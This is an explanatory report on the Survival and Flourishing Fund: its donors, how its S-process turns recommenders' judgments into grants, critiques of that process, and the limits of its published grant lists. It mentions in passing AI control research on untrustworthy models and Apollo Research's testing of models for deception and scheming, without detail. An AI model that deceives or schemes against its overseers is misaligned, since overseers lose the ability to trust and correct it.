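# What the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Grants Show About AI Safety Priorities

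## What is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and who else funds AI safety?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps a small number of wealthy donors decide which charities and projects to fund. It takes applications, recruits outside evaluators to judge them, and publishes a list of recommended grants after each round. Most of the money goes to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, has provided most of the funding.

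The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it runs a website and an evaluation process while the donors hold the money. It keeps one account of its own, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. Donors pay in, take the tax deduction at once, and later advise the charity on where the money should go.) SFF has no endowment to fund the grants it lists, so each grant needs a donor, whom SFF calls a Funder. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the Funder makes the final decision. The recipients can be charities, companies or individuals. A project without charity status usually receives its grant through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts the money on its behalf, which is why many entries in the published lists name two organizations.

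The fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. That money also came from Tallinn, whose donations BERI had been using to make grants to charities. BERI wanted someone else to take over the grantmaking.

At first SFF worked much like an ordinary small fund, and every grant in its two 2019 rounds came from its own account. In the first round of 2020, $650,000 came from the account, Tallinn paid $920,000 directly, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb added $250,000. By 2021 the account no longer appeared in the lists, and the donors were paying for all the grants themselves.

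McCaleb gave just under $1 million over the four rounds of 2020 and 2021. In 2021 the Casey and Family Foundation paid $500,000 for a single grant. A special round in 2024, on computer hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips, received $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, and $400,000 from the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, contributed far more when he joined Tallinn as a Funder in the 2026 Main Round. The amounts listed against his name add up to roughly $29 million of the $63.64 million total, so from 2026 onward a grant on SFF's list may have little to do with Tallinn. Moskovitz is also the main source of money for the largest AI safety funder.

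### Tallinn's money, and the people who built the fund

Jaan Tallinn was born in Tallinn, Estonia, in 1972. He co-founded Kazaa, an early file-sharing program, and was then a founding engineer of Skype. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, he also invested early in DeepMind, which Google now owns, and in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates and was one of SFF's evaluators in 2026, says Tallinn got into cryptocurrency early and did well from it, set up an investment firm called Metaplanet, and led Anthropic's Series A, its first large round of outside investment. Shapira also says that by 2026 Tallinn was one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

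The mix has probably shifted over time. Tallinn told Fortune (2020) that he had made one donation in cryptocurrency because he kept most of his personal wealth in that form, and selling it first would have meant paying capital gains tax and giving less. He could not yet invest in Anthropic, and its growth since then must have made the shares a much larger part of what he owns. The amount he can give rises and falls with the prices of these volatile assets.

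Tallinn gains when Anthropic grows because he owns a stake in it, but some of SFF's grantees exist to scrutinize companies like Anthropic. METR and Epoch AI, for example, measure what the newest AI models can do. Shapira finds this ironic but is cheerful about it, because part of the wealth that AI development creates funds work on its dangers.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked as a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded BERI and then established SFF with Tallinn's support. Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka designed the S-process (the S stands for simulation). SFF uses it to divide money among applicants by simulating how each evaluator, or "recommender", would spend it. Critch now runs a healthcare company and volunteers as BERI's president.

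Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, and has been involved in much of the field's other independent grantmaking. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he has helped distribute over $150 million through SFF and three other grant programs. At Tallinn's request, SFF included $9.62 million in grants from one of those programs, Lightspeed Grants, in its own results for the second half of 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the S-process and is open to any donor giving at least $100,000 that year.

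A separate organization, Survival and Flourishing Corp., runs SFF. Ethan Ashkie, a software engineer who has been its chief executive since 2023, oversees the grant evaluation software and the grant rounds. The corporation also processes grants from SFF's Initiative Committee, a smaller channel that chooses recipients without waiting for applications.

The field is small, and the people who built SFF's grant process have also received grants through it. SFF recommended $898,000 for Critch's research position at Berkeley in early 2021. Lightcone Infrastructure is a regular grantee. In 2026 SFF recommended about $3.7 million for it, of which $493,000 was conditional on Lightcone raising money elsewhere.

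### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

For most of SFF's history, Open Philanthropy was the dominant funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started Good Ventures in 2011 to give away the fortune he had made at Facebook. Good Ventures supplied the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff worked out where it should go.

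The couple's fortune has grown faster than they can spend it. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they have given away more than $4 billion so far, that Good Ventures holds about $10 billion more, and that Moskovitz personally holds another $11 billion. The largest share of their giving has gone to global health. Moskovitz, like Tallinn, invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. In early 2025 the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle, and by late that year it was worth an estimated $500 million. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest.

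Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it had begun to work for many donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Good Ventures remains its largest donor, but others supplied over $200 million of that total. The organization, its staff and its grantees carried over, so the two names refer to the same funder before and after the change.

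Besides its size, Coefficient Giving differs from SFF in having a permanent program staff. Its teams cover particular fields, and their members spend years getting to know the organizations in their area. They find most of their grantees through their own research, but they also publish requests for proposals, which are open calls describing the work a team wants to fund. One staff member investigates a possible grant and argues for it. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a change meant to speed up the process means that a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved $10 million to help him set up an institute.

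Staff base each decision on a rough threshold they call "the bar". The CEO letter describes the idea behind it as equalizing marginal returns. If the next dollar would do more good in one field than in another, money should move to the better field until the difference disappears. A good proposal can therefore be rejected because the money would do more good elsewhere. According to the letter, this approach has limits, since some of the best grants went to organizations that did not exist until staff recruited a founder.

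SFF recruits its evaluators for a single round, and the group changes regularly, so an applicant rejected one year may face quite different evaluators the next. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, a program officer can support an organization for a decade, or can decide that a whole line of work no longer meets the standard for funding and stop supporting it.

### How large each funder is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

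SFF had organized about $152 million in funding since 2019, according to a copy of its home page from early 2026 preserved by the reference site Longterm Wiki. The 2026 Main Round brings that to about $216 million. Not all of this money is for AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about $29 million of the $34.33 million SFF allocated in 2025 went to AI, with most of the rest split between biosecurity and various causes such as fertility and longevity. On those figures, Coefficient Giving spent about twelve times as much on AI as SFF that year.

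Several other funders now give more than SFF or soon will. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, gives estimates for most of them. These funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |
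| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| SFF (all causes) | $34 million | $64 million, Main Round only | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*; Survival and Flourishing Fund |

These numbers are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The bulletin's own estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is $400 million because it counts a broader set of grants. Some dollars appear twice because funders give to one another (SFF recommended $1.2 million for Longview in 2024). A commitment can also cover several years. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, compared with SFF's 2026 recommendation of $646,000 for the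 same organization.

The Long-Term Future Fund is one of the smaller funders. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.

### Alignment, agendas and agent foundations

Much of this money pays for work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to have. Alignment is hard because developers shape modern AI systems by rewarding good behavior in training, and a system can learn to behave well for reasons that stop applying once it becomes more capable or its situation changes.

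Researchers disagree about how to reduce the risk from AI, and funders tend to back approaches as much as people. An agenda here is a line of research or advocacy with its own theory of how to reduce that risk. AI control, for example, is a research agenda that looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy. Campaigning for governments to halt the development of more powerful AI is also an agenda. An agenda can continue after the organization that began it closes, or move elsewhere with a researcher who quits, so support for an organization's ideas does not always end when its grant does.

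Agent foundations is the agenda furthest from everyday AI engineering. It is mathematical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, and its supporters hope that a proper theory of them would make it possible, in principle, to align a very capable AI. One of Critch's research interests in this area, logical uncertainty, is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove or refute. Another, open-source game theory, is about how programs should deal with one another when each can read the other's code. Neither subject requires experiments on existing AI models, and outsiders find progress hard to judge, so it is difficult to fund the work based on visible results.

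SFF is too small to match Coefficient Giving's spending, but it could still matter a good deal if it paid for things that the larger funder would not. That depends on how far SFF's choices differed from Open Philanthropy's, given that the two drew on the same small pool of applicants. It also depends on whether SFF kept work going, and with how much money, when Open Philanthropy or another funder stopped funding an agenda or an organization.

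## How does the S-process turn individual judgments into grants?

In an SFF round, each recommender estimates how much good various amounts of money would do at each applicant, and the Funder makes similar estimates about the recommenders. A program then uses these estimates to simulate spending the budget, a thousand dollars at a time. Nobody votes on the applicants, so an applicant can get a large grant because one recommender rates it highly, even if the others think the project is a waste of money. The published list of grants can therefore differ greatly from what the same people would have agreed on as a committee.

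Zvi Mowshowitz described a round in detail in 2021, when he was one of the recommenders dividing $9.6 million. He has now taken part four times and says the core of the process is unchanged apart from an added preliminary screening.

### Getting into the round

A standing group of 30 to 40 people, called Speculators, screens applications. Tallinn or an advisor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) picks them, and they can approve early grants, called Speculation Grants, without waiting for the round. Under SFF's 2026 rules, an applicant who gets a Speculation Grant is guaranteed consideration in the full round. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had one. A recommender can also add an application that the Speculators passed over, but this is rare. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. SFF later deducts it from whatever the round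 recommends and replenishes the Speculator's budget.

Choosing the recommenders is one of the Funder's main ways of influencing the result. In 2021 Tallinn approached people he thought would be good at the job, then made the final selection using some rules of thumb and randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders. Typically three to six of the recommenders in a round have served before.

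The 2025 and 2026 rounds had three tracks. The Main Track had six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and Fairness Track recommenders look for uses of AI that empower the disempowered. For 2026, SFF planned to allocate $10–20 million to the Main Track and $2–4 million to each of the other two. Applicants can ask for the attention of a particular track, but recommenders on every track can fund any eligible applicant. SFF also set up separate 2026 rounds, with their own recommenders, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

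Before evaluations start, recommenders review the list of applicants and declare their conflicts of interest, and the group votes on each conflict. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and cannot fund it. This hurts the applicant less than it would under majority voting, since any other recommender can still fund it. However, Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone in 2021 and believes this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

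### Three numbers for each applicant

In the 2021 version of the software, a recommender entered three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the total at which another dollar would do no good, and the curvature of the line between those two points. These numbers define a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant already has.

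When the line is straight, the value of the next dollar after an applicant has received *x* dollars is

*v* × (1 − *x*/*m*)

where *v* is the value of the first dollar and *m* is the amount at which the value reaches zero. If *v* is 6 and *m* is $200,000, the next dollar is worth 4.5 once the applicant has $50,000. The 6 has no unit. A recommender who doubled every first-dollar value in their table would send the same money to the same places, because the program only compares a recommender's numbers with one another.

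Mowshowitz thought honest estimates for different charities should differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody entered numbers like that in 2021. The recommenders mostly used the scale to rank applicants.

The table also had a row for "hold", an imaginary organization that stood for keeping the money until a later round. Recommenders could give it a curve, as they did for real applicants, and any money it received went back to the funders. Holding money was a serious option in 2021, when there was more money than good places to put it. According to Mowshowitz, any one recommender in charge of the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it, and the group came close to spending it all only by combining everyone's favorites. By 2026, he would have been happy to see his choices get far more money than the round had.

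Recommenders revise their curves as they talk to applicants and read each other's notes. The 2021 group met four times, for hours each time. The software picked out applicants the recommenders disagreed about, and the group voted on which to discuss. Most of the effort went into cases where changing someone's mind might change the grants. Everyone's numbers became final at the end of the last meeting, and the 2026 rules set the same deadline.

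### Spending the budget on paper

The Funder reads the notes, reviews recordings of the discussions, and then draws a curve for each recommender. Each curve has the same three parameters, except that the first is now the value of the first dollar entrusted to that recommender, and the second is the most the Funder would entrust to them.

The program assigns $1,000 of the Funder's money to the recommender with the highest value on the Funder's curves, then gives it to the applicant that recommender values most at that point. These values fall slightly, and the program repeats the process with the next $1,000. Money from one recommender counts on everyone's curves, so if one recommender has given an applicant $100,000, that applicant is also $100,000 further along the other recommenders' curves. If the Funder trusts all the recommenders equally, they take turns. When a round has more than one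 Funder, as the 2021 round did, each can rank the recommenders differently.

Recommenders therefore have to finish their curves without knowing how much money they will direct. In 2021, the top recommender directed about twice as much as the bottom one, excluding money returned to the funders. The gaps were much larger in 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the three Freedom Track recommenders directed a total of $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million. They averaged about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders must have strongly influenced these amounts.

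In 2025, he could also adjust the final amounts. Funders can even make a grant that the S-process did not recommend, because of something they learned during the process.

### A worked example

Suppose three recommenders have $30,000 each to spend on three projects, and every curve is a straight line that reaches zero at $200,000. The first recommender values the first dollar to project P1 at 6, and the second values the first dollar to project P2 at 6. Each of these projects is worth nothing to the other two recommenders. All three value the first dollar to project C at 4.

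The first recommender puts all $30,000 into P1, because even after that the next dollar to P1 would be worth 6 × (1 − 30/200) = 5.1, while a dollar to C is worth at most 4. The second recommender puts everything into P2 for the same reason. The third has no interest in P1 or P2 and puts $30,000 into C.

If the $90,000 is pooled and spent according to the simple average of the three curves, the first dollar to P1 is worth (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2. The first dollar to P2 is also worth 2, but the first dollar to C is worth 4. Even after C has received the whole $90,000, its next dollar is worth 4 × (1 − 90/200) = 2.2, which is still more than 2, so P1 and P2 get nothing.

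| Project | Value of the first dollar to each recommender | Grant by turn-taking | Grant by the average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 6, 0, 0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| P2 | 0, 6, 0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | $30,000 | $90,000 |

Larger budgets would not lead the first two recommenders to fund C. If each of the three recommenders had $100,000, the first would still prefer P1 to C at every step, because P1 and C would receive money at the same rate. The averaged curve would begin to favor P1 and P2 once C had $100,000.

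Which result is better depends on why the recommenders disagree. If the first recommender knows something about P1 that the others missed, turn-taking lets that knowledge affect the grant, while averaging mostly discards it. If the first recommender is wrong about P1, averaging saves $30,000.

Averaging also requires a common scale. If the first recommender had written 60 and 40 instead of 6 and 4, turn-taking would produce the same grants, but the simple average would give about $62,000 to P1 and $28,000 to C. A person could gain influence just by writing bigger numbers. SFF does average the recommenders' curves, but it weights them to give each person equal influence.

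### The same effect in the 2025 results

The 2025 round had twelve human recommenders and a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves were that weighted average. The Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. SFF published how much of each grant came from each of the three tracks and from the Mean, so the results give some idea of which applicants had broad support and which had a few strong supporters.

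| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, look like P1 and P2. Nearly all their money came from a track with three recommenders, and none came from the Mean. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies policy, look more like C. More than half of each grant came from the Mean. Together these two received almost a third of the Mean's money, and 57 of the 88 entries on the list received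 none of it.

The parallel is imperfect because two of the six Main Track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were MIRI's president and chief executive. They would have had to recuse themselves, which left four people on that track who could fund it. If the software counts a recused recommender as a zero, MIRI's average would drop by a sixth even if Soares and Bourgon valued it no more than the other recommenders did. Three of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether recusals also affected other organizations.

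A zero from the Mean also does not show that the average recommender thought MIRI worthless. Once the Freedom Track had given it $1.56 million, additional money may have seemed more useful elsewhere.

Matching Pledges complicate the comparison further. SFF pays these only if the organization raises outside donations by a deadline, and the organization picks the matching rate. The algorithm took the outside money into account in 2025, so applicants who opted in got a boost. FAR AI and GovAI both chose the lowest rate, at which SFF pays 25 cents for every outside dollar. FAR AI would have to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000 pledge. MIRI and PIBBSS chose one-to-one matching. A low rate makes each SFF dollar appear to bring in more outside money, which could have helped FAR AI and GovAI with the Mean. But that can't be the whole explanation. Lightcone Infrastructure and the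 Effective Institutions Project also chose 25 cents, yet Lightcone received only $40,000 from the Mean and the Effective Institutions Project received nothing.

Even with these complications, MIRI and PIBBSS probably received much more under turn-taking than they would have if SFF had divided all its money according to the recommenders' average judgment. One sympathetic recommender can help an unusual research agenda more than mild approval from the whole group.

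### One enthusiast is enough

The S-process is vulnerable to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever takes the most favorable view, and that person may well be mistaken. The curves make this worse because they stop at zero, so a recommender who finds a project harmful has the same effect on the program as one who finds it unimpressive.

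Mowshowitz faced this problem in 2021, when he thought a few applicants would do harm. At first, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list, although the applicant would still receive the money. He and the others unanimously gave up this power, because anyone who declined to use it would have seemed to endorse the grant. SFF now marks grants that recommenders publicly disown. Two or more recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation to the company Ovelle Bio in 2025, and one disowned a $30,000 recommendation to Zig Zag Technology.

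Recommenders can sometimes persuade each other to drop a grant. In 2021, several organizations that recommenders had meant to fund got nothing after others argued that they were harmful. Mowshowitz would not give everyone a veto, because he thinks people are generally too ready to stop each other from doing things. He suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that the others could see, and paying first for the projects that most recommenders would fund on their own. The Synthetic Mean Recommender partly implements the second idea by adding money for projects with broad support, but it takes nothing from a grant that most of the group dislikes.

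Habryka counters that ordinary foundations have the opposite problem, because their staff share a reputation and so have good reason to present a united front to the donor. Under the S-process, he argues, people with different worldviews criticize one another's evaluations while the donor watches. His comments appear in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a comparison by Zach, a 2026 recommender. Zach was unsure that this keeps out charlatans, because recommenders competing for the Funder's money also have a reason to tell him what he wants to hear.

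### Asking for more, and being known

Mowshowitz's advice to applicants in 2021 included asking for lots of money. The formula for the curve explains why. Suppose a recommender's budget runs out when the best remaining dollar anywhere is worth *t*. An applicant with a straight-line curve will have received

*m* × (1 − *t*/*v*)

which is proportional to *m*, the amount it could supposedly use. With *v* at 4 and *t* at 2, an applicant who seems able to use $200,000 gets $100,000. One who seems able to use $400,000 gets $200,000, though its first dollar does no more good.

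A recommender can correct for this by drawing the curve to stay high up to the right amount and then drop sharply. Mowshowitz considered this a hack, and rather dishonest if one takes the inputs seriously. Applicants still need a credible plan for the money, but he worried that the system pushed organizations to grow beyond what they needed or could do well, since a charity that saves its grant for later may find it harder to raise the next one.

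Recommenders can also set the limits too low. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), Zach reports that a colleague's curves initially reached zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. The colleague raised some of them after Zach objected. Another recommender, who said they might be that colleague, replied that the numbers made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the critique.

Reputation was probably the bigger distortion in 2021. Recommenders knew little about most applicants at first, so they relied on their own or their friends' existing impressions. A vague doubt about someone's competence could badly hurt an applicant's chances, while some organizations got six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation. More than half the money went to organizations whose applications carried the branding of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most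 good. SFF has no formal connection to the movement, but people inside it knew about SFF and how to describe their work in terms its recommenders would recognize.

This limits how independent SFF's choices can be, because having separate people evaluate the applicants helps less if they have all heard the same things about them. Zach also complains that recommenders pay too little attention to how long an applicant's money will last and whether Good Ventures, a larger funder, would pay for the work anyway. If he is right, some SFF money replaces grants that Good Ventures would have made.

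He also thinks SFF has no institutional memory, because no one is responsible for following an organization from one year to the next. A commenter called this an overstatement, pointing to the returning recommenders, the permanent staff, and the Speculators who read applications every year. These people preserve some knowledge, but a recommender who serves for a few months is poorly placed to find someone to start a missing project.

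### Too many applications

Recommenders already felt short of time in 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz said he could not realistically have doubled his hours, and proposed hiring people to investigate applicants beforehand. The problem became much worse in 2026, with around 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. SFF nominally asked recommenders for 30 hours, but Mowshowitz says he has always spent more, sometimes several times more. Although he had good notes and already knew many of the applicants, he found he could not keep so many in his head and concluded that the process "was clearly breaking down".

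According to Zach, SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each from 0 to 4. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. He thinks he did not read any application in full, and says recommenders often worked from AI summaries. He also says the software lost some of his notes, and that many of his colleagues had never made grants before and misunderstood what their curves meant.

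SFF's staff disputed parts of this. They said that recommenders had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50, and that the software let them divide up the deeper investigations. The staff checked the edit log and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. They also argued that a shorter application form would attract more low-effort submissions, which would compete with the careful ones for attention.

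Spending 30 hours on even 50 applications leaves 36 minutes for each, before any meetings. The corrections show that SFF had considered the workload, but they don't really address the complaint that good evaluations take longer than this.

Applicants also wait about five months for a result. The main deadline was April 22, 2026, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September. Plans change in that time, and some projects cannot start or expand until they know they have a year's money. Speculation Grants help with the delay, and Speculators approved more than $8 million of them in April and May 2026.

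Zach also says SFF explained the details of Matching Pledges to recommenders only at the very end, and he suspects that several left the settings at their defaults. If so, some of the resulting recommendations will not match what those recommenders wanted.

His overall verdict is milder than his title suggests. He guesses that SFF's grants produce more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget, and he thinks the fund is clearly worth having. Mowshowitz agrees with the specific criticisms but is more positive overall.

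### Lightcone Commons

Both men hoped for improvements from Oliver Habryka's new platform, which uses the same basic method. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains that everyone ranks the projects by priority, and people who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one person would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second person pays the rest. The worked example above would give the same result, because the first two recommenders would run out of money before they reached C.

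Most of the changes respond to complaints about SFF. Evaluators (the platform's word for recommenders) can ignore applications outside their field and do not have to attend meetings. An application has four required parts, there are no tracks, and applicants don't need a Speculation Grant first. Matching Pledges get no special treatment in the software, so an evaluator has to judge whether the outside donations would have gone elsewhere. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. Habryka planned a round every three months, with evaluators free to stay on between rounds, which could build up some of the memory that Zach found missing.

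He kept the feature that exposes the S-process to the unilateralist's curse. No funder or evaluator can block a grant by another.

The platform also draws on many of the same people and much of the same money. Mowshowitz, Soares and Habryka signed up as evaluators for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others put in the same amount. Moskovitz offered about $5 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $2 million. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million. Applications closed on August 23, 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and published a report on them.

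## What can the published grant lists show, and what do they leave out?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) posts an announcement after each round, and its home page has a combined list of recommendations since 2019. Each row gives the round, the source of the money, the organization, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. These records show whom SFF chose to support and roughly how much it thought they should get, but it is much harder to work out what the money was for or how much of it arrived.

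### The six fields

Every 2025 entry gives the purpose as "general support", sometimes followed by the name of a project. A few 2026 entries are more specific. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has a grant for "AI scheming and governance work". Usually, though, readers have to look up what each organization was doing at the time to learn which agendas SFF funded. General support grants to the same organization can fund different work in different years. MIRI (2025), for example, says it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has more recently worked to raise the alarm about the race to superintelligent AI.

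The receiving charity is often a fiscal sponsor. In 2025, SFF recommended about $1.6 million through a charity called Ashgro, spread over eight entries that include AI Safety Camp and half of the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI is also a fiscal sponsor. Adding up the 2026 grants by receiving charity would give MIRI $851,000, but that money was for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI has no entry of its own that year.

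Organizations also change their names. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience appears as Alpenglow Group Limited in 2021 and 2022, so a search for its current name misses about $1.8 million in grants.

Since Moskovitz joined as a Funder, many rows have two sources and two amounts. For Apollo Research, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz.

A grant's round shows only roughly when the grantee received the money. Some 2025 grantees already had Speculation Grants before the announcement, while others had until September 30, 2026 to raise the donations that would release their Matching Pledges.

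### A listed amount is not a payment

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2025 recommendations by how far along the money was:

| Status at the announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended without a matching condition, not yet paid | $18.47 million |
| Payable only against outside donations | $9.71 million |
| Already paid as Speculation Grants | $6.15 million |
| Total recommended | $34.33 million |

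More than a quarter of the total was therefore conditional. Another $0.59 million had gone out in Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations. When this happens, the grantee keeps the larger amount. SFF lists the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, at $289,000, but CAIS had already received a Speculation Grant of $433,911, which is 50% more than the listed figure.

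When a Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation, the combined list gives the Speculation Grant for 2024 but the recommendation for 2025. As a result, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute's funding appears to fall by two-thirds, from $260,000 to $85,000. Its 2025 Speculation Grant was $235,000, so its funding fell by only about a tenth.

MIRI's 2025 grant shows how confusing the matching money can be. The combined list marks the whole $1,607,000 as matching money, and MIRI told its donors that SFF would match the first $1.6 million they gave. But the announcement divides the grant into a $215,000 Speculation Grant and a $1,392,000 Matching Pledge, so a reader would naturally assume that MIRI could keep the first part regardless of how much it raised. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individual supporters gave $1,802,437,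 and the match brought the total to $3,409,437. The difference is $1,607,000, so MIRI qualified for the full match.

Other grantees may not have met their targets, and a Matching Pledge counts as money received only once there is evidence that the organization did.

### The Lightspeed problem in 2023

SFF's published total for the second half of 2023, $21.29 million, combines decisions by different people (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). SFF's own recommenders accounted for $9.16 million. Another $9.62 million came from Lightspeed Grants, which had its own recommenders, and $2.51 million was money already paid out beyond what the two processes recommended. The first round of 2023 came to $21 million, so the published totals look flat across the year even though the amount going through the S-process fell by more than half.

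The two programs had similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest Funder of both. Lightspeed made its decisions first, and SFF took them into account to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. This makes a zero from SFF hard to interpret. For example, SFF's recommenders recommended nothing for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, but Lightspeed had already recommended $339,900 for it.

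Lightspeed paid in two installments, and the combined list leaves out the first. The worst case I found is the alignment research group Orthogonal, which is listed at $55,000 even though the amounts in the round announcement add up to $713,000.

That consists of a $438,000 first installment and a $275,000 Speculation Grant, which replaced the $55,000. Most of the individual researchers whom Lightspeed funded are missing from the combined list. James Payor is on it, but he first appears in 2025, two years after Lightspeed recommended $266,000 for his alignment research.

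### Money and applicants missing from the lists

Tallinn also gives through SFF's Initiative Committee. Its 28 listed grants for 2024 total $16.6 million, not far below the $19.01 million that recommenders directed in that year's main round. Lightcone Infrastructure received a recommendation of $513,500 in the round and another $1.92 million from the committee, so looking only at S-process grants would miss most of its support that year. The combined list has no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026, though SFF warns that recent recommendations may not be on it yet.

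Tallinn's personal gifts are even harder to find. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology without waiting for the round to finish. A note in the announcement explains the gift because the group was also recommended for $223,000 through the S-process. The combined list includes only the $223,000. A gift to someone who never applied would probably not appear in the announcement or the list.

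SFF doesn't name the applicants it turns down. The 2026 list has about 115 entries from around 200 applications, and an organization missing from it may have been turned down, may not have applied, or may already have had enough money. MIRI, for example, has no 2026 entry of its own, but it had roughly tripled its reserves through its fundraiser and new donations.

Even a recommended grant can be missing from the lists, since SFF publishes only "most" of its recommendations and revises the lists later. An informal tally of the 2024 round includes a $240,000 Speculation Grant to PIBBSS, but SFF's current list for that round does not include the grant. A grantee's absence from the lists for one year is therefore weak evidence that SFF stopped supporting them.

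SFF doesn't publish the reasons for its grants either, but recommenders may publish their own evaluations if they protect their colleagues' anonymity and the applicants' privacy. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) gave his views on organizations from the 2024 and 2025 rounds. He also covered some that had never applied, and said a lack of time had forced him to rely heavily on heuristics. His post helps explain what one of the twelve recommenders thought.

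The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists grants that recommenders wanted beyond what Tallinn had agreed to pay for. SFF published these recommendations in the hope that other donors would fund them. They are evidence of the recommenders' enthusiasm and should not be counted as SFF's spending.

SFF marks publicly disowned grants with asterisks, which provide a little evidence of disagreement. It used none in the second round of 2023. In 2024 it put two asterisks, meaning two or more objectors, beside a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute, all from the Freedom Track. The combined list omits the asterisks, and a grant without one may still have had critics who kept quiet.

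### Different people, different grants

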